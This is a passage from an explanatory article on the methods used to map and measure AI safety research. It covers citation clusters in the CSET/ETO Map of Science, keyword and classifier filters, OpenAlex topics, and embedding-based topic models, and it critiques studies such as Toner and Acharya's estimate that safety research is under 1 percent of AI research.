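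About once a month, ETO adds newer articles to the existing clusters, putting each in the cluster it cites most. For example, a new paper on jailbreaks might have 30 references, of which 12 are to papers in a cluster on language modelling, 9 to a cluster on adversarial examples for image classifiers, and the rest to other clusters. It would go into the language modelling cluster. Even if a thousand papers on jailbreaks cite each other heavily, they can't form their own cluster until ETO recomputes the whole map, so until then a new field appears only as growth in older clusters.

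Since April 2026, every cluster has had a title and a one-sentence summary. Before that, users had only an ID number and a list of keywords, according to ETO's *New update to the Map of Science*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview writes the titles from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of ten core articles, and a second prompt checks the wording. ETO chooses core articles from the past five years, so a cluster could have a title about language models even though older papers on other systems determined its boundaries. The prompt does not include the titles of the cluster's other articles, which usually number in the hundreds.

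### Different runs, data and resolutions

ETO reports that, on average, fewer than 1 percent of articles switch clusters between runs of the current method. ETO had already removed the links that made earlier runs differ, so unfiltered Leiden runs would probably be much less consistent. The figure is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but much weaker evidence that the clusters match real research areas.

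To test stability, Rahkovsky and colleagues instead ran ten clusterings with different random seeds on articles from 2005–2014, 2005–2015 and 2005–2016. Modularity barely changed, with a mean of 0.183 and a standard deviation of 0.0018. But clusterings with almost the same modularity can still group the papers differently, as the tie in the worked example shows.

Recomputing clusters with new data can move papers between them. Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, sorts papers into ten broad topics and many narrower ones with an algorithm from Leiden University. It adds new papers to existing topics every month, according to its *Introducing Citation Topics* (2020), and sometimes recomputes the topics. When it did so in 2023, between 89.4 and 97.9 percent of the papers in each broad topic stayed in that topic, according to Clarivate's *Citation Topics*. Papers probably moved between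 the narrower topics more often, because there are many more of them.

The number of research areas on a map depends on its resolution. *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* (2025), from the Centre for Science and Technology Studies, the Leiden University group behind the Leiden algorithm, sorts 87 million papers into 4,521 clusters at its finest level, or about 19,000 papers each. CSET's 2021 clusters averaged about 830 papers. The 56,000 or so safety articles that ETO counted for 2019–2024 would fill about three of the Leiden clusters or nearly 70 of CSET's. AI safety might therefore look like a single specialty on the first map and dozens of small ones on the second.

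Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied an earlier Potts model and knew of no principle for choosing the right resolution in advance. They also doubted that any single setting could find all the groups in a network when their sizes vary widely. Topics in safety research vary this way, with 657 papers on interpretability and 9 on control in the conference count. A setting fine enough to give control its own cluster would probably split interpretability into many pieces. CSET's 50-paper minimum would still remove the control cluster unless it gained papers from outside the conferences.

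### Topics that maps recover well or badly

Even at a well-chosen resolution, a map represents some kinds of topic better than others. *Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge* (Bascur, Costas and Verberne, 2024) describes this bias as inherent in traditional maps. For example, diseases cluster well, while geographical locations do not. This is probably because researchers working on a disease build on each other's results, whereas a study of malaria in Kenya and one of soil erosion in Kenya have little reason to cite each other.

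Safety topics probably differ in the same way. Papers on adversarial examples share attacks, defences and benchmarks, so they often cite each other. Papers that share only a concern about where AI is heading may draw on economics, law or philosophy, so they would probably scatter across other fields' clusters, like the reward learning papers in Toner and Acharya's example. If so, a map could make adversarial robustness look like a more coherent field than existential safety, even if the same number of people worked on each.

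Rahkovsky and colleagues used review articles as an outside standard for checking a map of clusters, assuming that a review usually covers one coherent topic. On average, 24 percent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. With more than 100,000 clusters, chance would produce almost none, so the clusters clearly capture something about topics. But about three-quarters of the works that a reviewer thought relevant were in other clusters. The test also counted any article with between 100 and 1,000 references as a review, which would include some long papers on several topics.

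Asking experts to judge a map is often inconclusive. Experts tend to accept most of the map and object to details, and they may apply different criteria or judge their own specialties more closely than the rest of the map. Seeing the map can also change how they think about the field, which makes their agreement with it less informative.

Matthias Held, Jochen Gläser and their colleagues have repeatedly criticised these methods, and several of their papers are listed in the bibliography of Bascur Cifuentes (2026), *Science maps for information retrieval*. According to the title of a 2020 paper by Held, Grit Laudel and Gläser, recovering topics may be impossible with only one algorithm and one way of modelling the data. CSET's move from citations alone to citations plus text partly meets this objection, but CSET combines both kinds of link into one network and still applies one algorithm at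 one resolution.

### Whether there is a correct answer

Mapmakers reasonably reply that papers have no single true grouping for an algorithm to miss. One reader would group a paper on adversarial attacks against medical image classifiers with security research and another with radiology, so a clustering that puts each paper in one place can't suit every reader. On this view, a map should be judged by whether it serves its purpose. Bascur and colleagues conclude from the same idea that, if the choice of data affects which topics emerge, mapmakers could choose the data to suit users' needs.

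The reply works well when CSET's map is used for browsing. ETO tells users that an expert might group publications differently, and that the map shows a single point in time and isn't built to explain how a field's composition has changed. A policy analyst looking for active research on power grids can tolerate some misplaced papers because they will read the ones that matter.

Clusters are less reliable as evidence about a field, for example that interpretability and robustness research have little to do with each other. The separation may come from the resolution γ, the removal of unstable links or the age of the papers whose citations set the boundary. Anyone making such a claim should check whether the separation persists at several resolutions, with and without text similarity. In the worked example, the two groups separate from γ = 0.25 to 1, a wide range, but with 14 links between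 them instead of 4, they would separate only above 0.875.

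## What citation clusters showed about safety research

Toner and Acharya looked for AI safety on CSET's map using categories that experts had already drawn up. They relied mainly on a 2018 DeepMind post, which divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance, and on the research topics that the funder Open Philanthropy listed for its AI fellowship. They also used a 2018 literature review by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Because the categories were chosen in advance, the clusters could show whether the papers in each category cite one another and which other papers are near them on the map, but not what the categories of safety research are.

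| Category | What it covers | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | "adversarial learning", "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "machine learning security", "safety margin", "error correction", "graceful degradation", and three spellings of "failsafe" |
| Interpretability | Understanding how models work inside | interpretab*, explainab*, "transparency" |
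| Reward learning | Systems that infer their goal from people | "value", "reward", "imitation" or "inverse reinforcement" followed by "learning"; "corrigibility", "human feedback", "scalable supervision", "specification gaming", "wireheading" |
| General | Any of the above | "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "AI alignment" |

The list oddly includes "error correction" but leaves out "distributional shift" for being too common. Engineers use "error correction" to mean repairing garbled signals, and language researchers use it to mean fixing spelling and grammar. One of the clusters that Toner and Acharya later rejected by hand was about spelling correction, and it was probably included because of this keyword.

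### From 42 clusters to eight

A cluster made the initial list if at least 5 percent of its papers contained a keyword and at least 50 percent were AI papers. Forty-two clusters met both criteria.

For each of these, Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years: the ten most cited, the ten with the most links to the rest of the cluster, and up to ten reviews. They removed 29 clusters at this stage, on subjects such as visual navigation and electronic health records. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the other 13, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within 10 percentage points. By the standard formula, that takes between 75 and 94 papers per cluster, or about 1,100 in total. They dropped every cluster in which that share was below 40 percent, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

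| Category | What the cluster is mostly about | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Techniques for making models, especially neural networks, more interpretable | 3,521 | 86% |
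| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people, mostly by imitating demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Other ways for people to train robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Robustness has 6,154 papers, interpretability 5,004 and reward learning 4,039. The last two rows have two estimates because the brief gives the higher figure in its main text and the lower one in its appendix. The gap between 81 and 56 percent is too wide for the stated margin of 10 points, so at least one figure is probably a mistake or comes from an earlier reading with a different standard. Both are above 40 percent, so the cluster would have been kept either way, but using the lower figure reduces the relevant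 share of reward learning papers from 72 to 63 percent.

The 40 percent threshold mattered very little. Toner and Acharya's estimates were at least 56 percent for every cluster they kept and at most 28 percent for every cluster they dropped at this stage, so any threshold between 28 and 56 percent would have given the same eight clusters. They estimated that the five dropped clusters held only about 530 relevant papers, compared with more than 12,000 in the eight they kept.

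All five rejected clusters were candidates for interpretability. Four covered data visualisation, robot movements that people can anticipate, language processing, and "disentangled" representations that match real-world concepts more closely. Toner and Acharya couldn't find a common theme in the fifth, which included papers on negotiation and English classes. Words like "interpretable" appear in many kinds of machine learning paper, which would explain why only two of the seven interpretability candidates were kept, while all six from the other two categories were.

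The earlier reading of titles probably affected the result more. Toner and Acharya read only the titles of the most prominent papers, and they did not estimate how many relevant papers the 29 rejected clusters contained. A large cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning could contain a hundred safety papers with none of them among the 30 titles.

### Clusters follow citations, not purposes

The robustness clusters match an expert category most clearly. The cluster on adversarial examples contains 29 percent of the papers in the eight clusters, and Toner and Acharya judged nearly every paper they sampled from it relevant. The eight clusters contain almost no robustness papers from before 2014. The two most cited works, from 2014 and 2015, are among those that introduced adversarial examples, and one of them had over 6,000 citations when the brief came out. A citation algorithm can easily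 group papers when almost all of them cite the same two works.

Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. That is possible, but some of the apparent neglect in the 2022 result probably came from their choice of keywords. "Adversarial learning", "adversarial example" and "machine learning security" all concern attacks, and the search left out the usual phrase for failures on unfamiliar data, although their definition of robustness includes such failures. When ETO used its trained classifier to pick out prominent, fast-growing safety clusters from the map in 2024, one of the themes was out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data.

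Interpretability research split into two clusters. Researchers in one extract decision rules from a trained network, such as "if income is below this level, refuse the loan", while researchers in the other study what a network's internal parts respond to. The two groups have much the same purpose but cite different work. The most cited paper in the two clusters, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014), shows what the layers of an image-recognition network detect and has more than twice as many citations as the next.

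Reward learning fits the expert category least well. All three of its clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact, and the three most cited works, from 2000, 2004 and 2009, are about inverse reinforcement learning and robots that learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that would explain observed behaviour. Safety researchers care about it because it could spare people from having to specify exactly what they want. But Toner and Acharya found that much of the work in these clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

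Toner and Acharya also counted papers on imitation as reward learning, but called the decision borderline. A robot that copies how a person folds a towel need not learn anything about what the person wants. Imitation papers make up most of the largest reward learning cluster. If they had been excluded, that cluster would almost certainly have fallen below 40 percent, and reward learning would have lost 2,252 of its 4,039 papers.

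A cluster of papers shows who cites whom, which is only sometimes a guide to why they do the research. If researchers who work on reward learning for safety reasons mostly cite roboticists, then reward learning was part of robotics at the time, regardless of how it was described in safety agendas. Clusters are useful for showing this, but counting their papers doesn't measure how much work people do for the sake of safety.

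The robotics result is also probably out of date. In the later count of papers at three machine learning conferences, alignment training was the second largest safety subdomain, and much of that work adjusts language models to human preferences.

The United States led in all three categories, and the European Union came a close second in interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may have encouraged this, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But the EU also came second in reward learning, which has nothing to do with such a right, so its rank alone is weak support for their suggestion. China's research grew quickly in robustness but lagged far behind in interpretability. An informal search with Chinese translations of the keywords found no further clusters.

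### Concrete Problems among the futurists

A cluster that Toner and Acharya found by accident best shows the limits of the method. They describe its 1,268 papers as a grab bag on the future of AI, with philosophical work on AI risk and some technical safety research. Its most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The next three are, in order, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

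Amodei and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems* to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Its purpose fits the technical clusters, but it probably ended up with Kurzweil and Bostrom because of how people cite it. A paper that opens by saying that advanced AI may be dangerous can cite Amodei and Bostrom in that sentence and then discuss something else. Toner and Acharya make a similar point about *Mind Children*, which they think many people cite only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing or walking.

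The search criteria missed this cluster because fewer than half of its papers were classified as AI papers. The classifier was trained on arXiv papers, so it might well classify a philosophical essay on superintelligence as not about AI, and books from 1988 and 2005 are too old for it to label at all. In 2021, CSET advised relying only on clusters in which at least half of the papers had a label.

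Even without the AI test, the cluster, which contains some of the best-known works on AI risk, might not have made the final list. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41 percent of its papers were relevant, one point above their threshold, with a margin of error of 10 points, so a different random sample could have put it below the threshold.

### What "less than 1 percent" measures

Toner and Acharya compared their eight clusters with the nearly 2,000 clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI. Those clusters contained over 1.9 million papers. The eight clusters account for about 0.8 percent of those papers, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety research may be less than 1 percent of AI research.

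Most of the measurable errors are small. Removing the irrelevant papers from the eight clusters lowers the figure to just under 0.7 percent. Adding the relevant papers from the five dropped clusters and the AI futures cluster then raises it back to just over 0.7 percent.

The unmeasured error, from relevant papers outside the eight clusters, could be much larger. If just 1 in 100 of the remaining papers in the AI clusters were relevant, that would add almost 19,000 papers, more than the eight clusters contain, and raise the share to about 1.7 percent. The estimate measures how much AI research took place in clusters dominated by three kinds of safety work. It gives little information about safety papers scattered elsewhere, and it deliberately excludes subjects such as fairness and governance.

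An update in August 2021 dissolved the old clusters before the brief came out. Toner and Acharya called the closest new matches fairly similar. But in a 2023 CSET study, the new cluster closest to the one without a theme had two main subjects, explainable reinforcement learning and systems that generate explanations for human users. Either the update had separated these papers from others that the old map had mixed them with, or the two pairs of readers interpreted the same papers very differently.

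### Thirteen words for trustworthy AI

*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) used clusters to correct a keyword search. The search started with 13 terms from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. At least one of them appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14 percent of all AI papers in CSET's corpus.

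Many of those papers have nothing to do with trustworthy AI. Toney and Probasco had found earlier that a paper with "safety" in its abstract might be about using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. CSET also reported that researchers were evenly split over whether "bias" meant unfair discrimination or a technical component of an algorithm. So Toney and Probasco looked for clusters in which at least 25 percent of papers used one of the terms, instead of reading the papers, and found 18 such clusters.

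| Subject | Clusters | Papers using a trustworthy AI term |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on neural networks, including language models | 3 | 40–50% |
| Fooling face and iris scanners | 3 | 25–28% |
| Privacy, including learning from data that stays on users' devices | 4 | 27–38% |
| Explaining models and agents | 2 | 34–52% |
| Fairness and gender bias | 2 | 30–43% |
| Testing and verifying neural networks | 1 | 50% |
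| Estimating a model's uncertainty | 1 | 30% |
| Watermarking neural networks | 1 | 27% |
| Security of robot software | 1 | 28% |

Toney and Probasco then read the titles of the best-connected papers in each cluster and found all of them relevant, even those whose titles contained none of the 13 terms. This is decent evidence that a cluster with many keyword matches has a relevant core. It's weaker evidence for their claim that clusters perform better than keyword searches, because the best-connected papers are the most typical. A random sample from each cluster, like those Toner and Acharya took, would have been a harder test.

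*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) is an example of what citations can add. It introduced adversarial examples, but the only trustworthy AI term in its title or abstract is "interpretable", so a keyword search would put it with interpretability. The citation clusters put it with adversarial attacks, where most people who know the field would look for it.

The choice of words still determined what the clusters could show. The 18 clusters include the closest matches for all three of Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters and the larger of their interpretability clusters, but none of the matches for their three reward learning clusters. NIST's list has no word for giving a system the right goal, so a cluster about that would have to qualify for another reason. Although both studies drew on the same map, a reader of the 2022 brief would conclude that reward learning is one of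 the three main parts of the field, while the 2023 brief doesn't mention it.

### Reliability, safety and robustness everywhere

Toney and Probasco also noticed that the most common terms were rarely the leading terms in a cluster. They counted how many of the map's 166,000 clusters contained an AI paper that used each term.

| Term | Clusters | Term | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 | Privacy | 2,620 |
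| Safety | 9,120 | Transparency | 1,867 |
| Robustness | 8,758 | Explainability | 1,802 |
| Bias | 7,334 | Resilience | 1,188 |
| Security | 6,882 | Fairness | 958 |
| Interpretability | 4,070 | Accountability | 608 |
| Trust | 3,823 | | |

They conclude that reliability, safety and robustness are qualities that researchers want in almost any system, while interpretability, privacy and fairness are closer to research areas. This is plausible, but the table alone doesn't establish it. A word that appears in 600 papers can't appear in more than 600 clusters, so rare words will always look concentrated. Accountability appears in the fewest clusters, yet it isn't the leading term in any of the 18.

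ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a follow-up to the study, counted 29,858 articles from the previous five years in the 18 clusters. Even if half of them used a trustworthy AI term, that would be about 15,000 articles, compared with 322,209 matches in the whole corpus. The periods differ, but probably fewer than one in ten papers that use such a term are in a cluster devoted to trustworthy AI. The others are spread across the rest of the map. Some use the word in a different sense, while some are about making something like a crop-disease detector more robust. CSET also observed that explainable AI had become a research area but trustworthy AI had not.

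ETO noted that its classifier had found a similar number of AI safety articles, about 30,000, for the same five years, but warned that the two definitions only overlap. The similar totals are mostly a coincidence, since four of the 18 clusters are about privacy, which ETO's definition of safety mostly leaves out.

In the study's cluster on adversarial attacks, the fraction of papers using a trustworthy AI term rose from 25 to 57 percent as the cluster grew from about 2017. It rose from 42 to 63 percent in the cluster on explainable AI, and from 24 to 45 percent in the one on federated learning, which trains a model on many devices without collecting their data. Each cluster covered roughly the same subject throughout, so part of the rise probably reflects a change in vocabulary. Because of the rise, a keyword count of safety research in the adversarial cluster would have more than doubled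 even if the number of papers had stayed the same. The content may have changed too, for example if researchers moved from inventing attacks to building robust defences.

### The Map's 10 percent rule

Since December 2023, users of the public Map of Science have been able to filter it for AI safety without having to choose keywords. According to ETO, the filter returns every cluster in which ETO's trained classifier labeled at least 10 percent of the articles from the past five years as safety research. Users can change this threshold.

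Ten percent is a low threshold compared with those in the two briefs. By Toner and Acharya's own estimates, all 13 clusters on their shortlist would have passed it, since the least relevant was at 12 percent, and so would the AI futures cluster. About 70 percent of the 19,240 papers in these 14 clusters were relevant, compared with just over 80 percent in the chosen eight. The rule would therefore have included *Concrete Problems*, but also many papers on data visualisation and robot motion.

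The classifier's mistakes matter more at a low threshold. Its false positive rate was about 13 percent on validation articles that often resembled safety research, so a cluster of similar articles could pass the 10 percent test without containing any safety papers. Mistakes also matter more in small clusters. The map that Toney and Probasco used in 2023 displayed clusters with as few as five recent articles, and one wrong label would have been enough for a cluster of that size to pass a 10 percent test.

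The filter can also wrongly leave out a large cluster that contains many safety papers. If a cluster on language models had 6,000 recent articles and 500 of them were about jailbreaks, its safety share would be 8 percent and the filter would leave it out. Those 500 articles would outnumber all the papers in the smallest of Toner and Acharya's eight clusters. Such omissions could be common now, because ETO adds new articles to existing clusters and most research on the safety of language models is new.

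ETO's documentation gives the rule but doesn't list the clusters that meet it. Anyone can apply the filter and download the results as a table, though they can change with each monthly update. The 2024 ETO search gives some idea of what a stricter query returned on the old map. Besides out-of-distribution detection, the notable clusters covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. All four also appear among the 18 trustworthy AI clusters, and none is about giving systems the right goals. ETO warns that the clusters in the redesigned map of December 2025 don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

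### Safety papers in OpenAlex's topics

Researchers who don't want to build their own map can use the topics in OpenAlex, an open publication database. OpenAlex's *Topics* describes 4,516 topics, grouped into 252 subfields, 26 fields and 4 domains, with up to three topics for each work. Researchers could look for a safety topic there and count its papers.

The list is based on a classification van Eck and Waltman describe in *An open approach for classifying research publications*. They ran the Leiden algorithm on the citations among 71 million publications from 2000 to 2023, which gave 4,521 research areas. They then had GPT-3.5 name each area from the titles of its 250 most cited publications, for slightly less than 50 dollars. They thought the names seemed good but did not evaluate them systematically.

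None of these areas is likely to be devoted to alignment. The average area has about 15,700 publications, slightly more than all eight of Toner and Acharya's clusters combined. The finest level also has a threshold of 1,000 publications, apparently a minimum size. An area combining robotics and reward learning would be named after its most cited titles, which would probably be about robots.

The list is also old for this field, because Van Eck and Waltman used data from November 2023, before most of the research on aligning language models existed. A later edition of the classification from the Centre for Science and Technology Studies covers publications up to 2024 but has the same number of areas at all three levels of detail. A fresh run of the algorithm would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so the centre presumably sorted the newer papers into the existing areas. OpenAlex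 also kept its list when it replaced its classifier in October 2026. If alignment had no topic in 2023, it still has none, and every alignment paper goes to the nearest older topic. A paper on reward hacking in chatbots might go to reinforcement learning, language processing or the ethics of technology, depending on how its abstract describes the problem.

Pasin (2024), in *Unpacking OpenAlex topics classification*, checked where the old classifier had put publications that he knew. He found a book on medieval Scotland under a topic about Wales, and a paper on databases and user interfaces under language processing. His own work on organising data for the web was partly under the statistical mechanics of complex networks. He wondered whether the clusters might represent groups of connected researchers, perhaps around a subject that they don't yet see as distinct. A few spot checks can't show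 how common such cases are, but his suggestion fits what happened to *Concrete Problems*.

OpenAlex's old classifier learned to predict a work's citation cluster from its title, abstract, journal and citations. The new one, a language model, does not use citations and picks the topics that best match the text. Two AI judges from different companies read a random set of works and chose the best topic for each without seeing either classifier's answer. The new classifier matched their choices 81.7 percent of the time, and the old one 24.8 percent.

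The old classifier only predicted the clusters, and it did badly on works without an abstract, so that gap doesn't mean that citation clusters are wrong three-quarters of the time. OpenAlex also says that the test favours the new classifier because it measures fit to the text. On arXiv papers, the old classifier's field matched the authors' own category 75 percent of the time, against 83 percent for the new one. Safety papers on arXiv have abstracts and are mostly in English, so the old classifier probably did better on them than on the random works. But the arXiv test only checked the 26 broad fields, and papers on interpretability and papers on data poisoning would normally both count as computer science.

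OpenAlex topics now combine the two approaches. Citations from 2023 and earlier set the boundaries between topics, and the wording of each paper determines which topic it is assigned to. Someone tracking papers on explainable AI by topic, for example, would see a jump in October 2026 that has nothing to do with research. OpenAlex has kept a copy of the old assignments from October 5, 2026, so they can measure that jump before interpreting the trend.

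## Clustering safety papers by their wording

OpenAlex uses citations to define its topics and wording to assign papers to them, but some researchers use wording for both. This lets them include forum posts and new preprints, which have few or no citations, and they need only each paper's title and abstract. They use topic models, which infer recurring groups of words from many texts and assign each text to one or more groups. Many people also use the term for clusters of embeddings.

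### Word counts and matrix factorisation

The older procedure starts with a table that has a row for each abstract and a column for each word. Each cell holds a weight called TF-IDF, which is high if the word appears often in that abstract but in few others. "Jailbreak" therefore usually gets a higher weight than "model".

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. One gives the weight of each word in each topic, and the other gives the weight of each topic in each abstract. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so the method describes every abstract as a sum of topics.

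Suppose one topic gives a weight of 1 to "jailbreak" and "attack", and another gives a weight of 1 to "moral" and "value". An abstract about using moral arguments to jailbreak a chatbot might have a weight of 2 for each of the first two words and 1 for each of the other two. NMF would represent it as two parts of the jailbreak topic and one part of the morality topic. A researcher who wants one topic per paper would assign it to the topic with the larger part, jailbreaks.

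The researcher has to choose the number of topics before the calculation starts. The same is true of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older and widely used topic model that treats each text as words drawn at random from a mixture of topics.

### Embeddings, UMAP and clustering

Word counts treat "jailbreak" and "prompt attack" as unrelated, whereas embeddings can place them close together. The usual procedure has three steps:

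1. **Embed.** A language model turns each title and abstract into an embedding, usually several hundred numbers long.
2. **Compress.** A program called UMAP finds each paper's nearest neighbours and then arranges all the papers in fewer dimensions, often two, so that neighbours stay close. The researcher sets how many neighbours it considers and how tightly it can pack the papers.
3. **Group.** An algorithm, usually k-means or HDBSCAN, divides the papers into clusters.

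In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each paper to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. HDBSCAN looks for regions where papers are densely packed and leaves the papers between them ungrouped as noise. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters, and this setting has a large effect on how many clusters HDBSCAN finds.

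| Method | What fixes the number of groups | What happens to papers that fit no group |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | The number of topics the researcher chooses | They go to the topic with the highest weight |
| k-means | The number of clusters the researcher chooses | They go to the nearest centre |
| HDBSCAN | The minimum cluster size, a density setting and any earlier UMAP settings | They stay ungrouped |

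BERTopic, a popular software package, runs embedding, UMAP and HDBSCAN in sequence and lists each group's typical words. It can also merge groups down to a number the researcher sets.

### The 2022 map of alignment research

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known map of this kind. It was a project of the sixth AI Safety Camp. The team collected articles from many sources and analysed the two largest that didn't overlap, the Alignment Forum and arXiv. Including forum posts was important because the keyword studies had left them out. For the papers, the team started with a bibliography of safety research from early 2020 and added others from existing lists or on their own judgement. They were strict, to keep irrelevant papers out.

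Each title and abstract was embedded with SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that produces 768 numbers per text, and the results were grouped with k-means. The number of clusters, k, was chosen with the elbow method, which measures how far papers are from their cluster centres for each k. The total distance generally falls as k rises, so the researcher looks for the point where the fall slows down. If the total were 52 for three clusters, 41 for four, 33 for five, 31 for six and 30 for seven, the bend would be at five.

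Kirchner and colleagues settled on five clusters. The bend is often less clear with real data, and the full manuscript, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), calls the number partly subjective. The team gave the clusters these names:

- **Agent alignment** is about systems that act in an environment, which researchers typically train by reinforcement learning.
- **Alignment foundations** is about formal and conceptual groundwork.
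- **Tool alignment** is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **AI governance** is about the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- **Value alignment** is about understanding human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them.

The alignment foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had little connection to agent alignment and tool alignment. Most of this work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote much of it. The team concluded that this research was insular and poorly integrated with applied work.

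Part of that separation may come from writing style. The team acknowledges that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers bias the embedding, and one reader noticed that a dimension of the map strongly tracked the difference between academic and forum writing. A cluster made up mostly of posts could therefore look isolated even if its authors work on the same problems as everyone else.

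### The classifier and the missing arXiv papers

The data also seemed to show that alignment publications on arXiv had recently declined. The team suspected a gap in their collection, since most of the lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier. To fill it, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish alignment articles from the articles they cite. They then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) and kept those above 75 percent. They chose this threshold by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming the papers.

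According to the manuscript, this added 4,621 papers, and the classifier had an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen relevant article higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.75 is only moderately good, but the task was hard because many articles that alignment research cites are close to alignment.

Adding the new papers turned the decline into a rapid rise. The decline was almost certainly an artefact, as the team said, but the size of the rise is less certain. The number of cs.AI papers was also growing, so a classifier that wrongly accepts a fixed fraction of them would add more irrelevant papers every year.

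The team then checked whether the five clusters survived the additions by running UMAP again on the enlarged collection. The original clusters still occupied distinct regions. This is a weak test because adding papers doesn't change the embeddings of the old ones, so UMAP was likely to keep drawing the same articles close together. A reader asked whether the clusters would look different if the missing papers had been there from the start. One of the researchers replied that they might look slightly different if the team also reran k-means. Rerunning it and comparing the two groupings of the original articles would have been a better test.

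The new papers also filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. This suggests that the gap came partly from which papers the team had collected.

The map is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, and none of its five clusters is about interpretability, the largest subdomain in the later conference counts. Toner and Acharya's citation clusters, from around the same time, included about 5,000 interpretability papers. The map probably lacks an interpretability cluster because the team started from lists of research motivated by the risks of advanced AI, and much interpretability work was done for other reasons.

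The dataset stayed in use longer than the clusters. *AI Alignment Literature*, a September 2022 blog post, describes a group of volunteer software engineers who had moved to full-time safety work and planned to make the dataset searchable. Posts announcing an alignment search tool in April 2023 and a safety chatbot in December 2023 link to the original project, as does a widely read November 2023 review of safety research agendas.

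### Ten topics beside hand labels

Researchers have since combined topic models with much more reading. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied how language processing researchers decide what counts as socially desirable behaviour in AI systems. They started with 37,260 papers published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and kept 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "moral", "prefer" and "feedback".

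They then used BERTopic to sort these papers into 20 groups and threw out ten that seemed to be about other subjects, such as medicine, translation and writing code. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and found 497 about alignment. They classed 206 of these as purely technical and 291 as sociotechnical, meaning they also addressed social aspects. This ratio doesn't show how alignment research as a whole divides, because keywords like "moral" favour social work.

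Nobody read the papers in the ten discarded groups. The paper's text gives their number as 373, but the group sizes add up to 298, which is also consistent with the 790 papers that remained. Of the papers the annotators read, 63 percent were about alignment. If 10 percent of the discarded papers were too, the filter lost about 30 relevant papers, or 6 percent of the final total. Reading a sample of 50 discarded papers would have given a rough estimate of the loss.

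After removing ten papers that weren't only about text, Dönmez and Falenska were left with 281 sociotechnical papers. The annotators labelled each paper's alignment target, meaning the behaviour the system was supposed to have, and could give a paper several labels. Separately, NMF assigned each paper's abstract to one of ten topics. The table pairs each hand label with the topic that has the closest name.

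| Subject | Papers with the hand label | Papers in the closest topic |
|---|---|---|
| No clear target | 69 | – |
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Personalisation | 31 | 25 |
| Morality and ethics | 26 | 22 |
| Factuality | 22 | 17 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |
| Languages | 10 | 21 |
| Learning from feedback and preferences | – | 75 (two topics) |

The annotators, who labeled papers by purpose, found twice as many safety papers as the topic model did. They would label a paper "safety" if it trained a chatbot on human preferences to make it safer. But most of that paper's words would be about preferences and rewards, so NMF could easily put it in one of the preference topics, which describe methods.

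The most common hand label was "underspecified", given to the quarter of papers whose abstracts didn't clearly state what the system should do. This is one of the study's main findings, but the topics don't show it, because NMF assigns every paper to one of the ten topics however vague its abstract is.

The choice of ten topics also affects which subject looks largest. Dönmez and Falenska combined the ten into seven broader themes, using the same papers and the same calculation. Bias is the largest of the ten topics, with 45 papers. Among the seven themes, learning from preferences is the largest, with 75 papers, followed by the combined theme of values, morality and culture, with 66, and then bias.

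### How closely computed and expert groups agree

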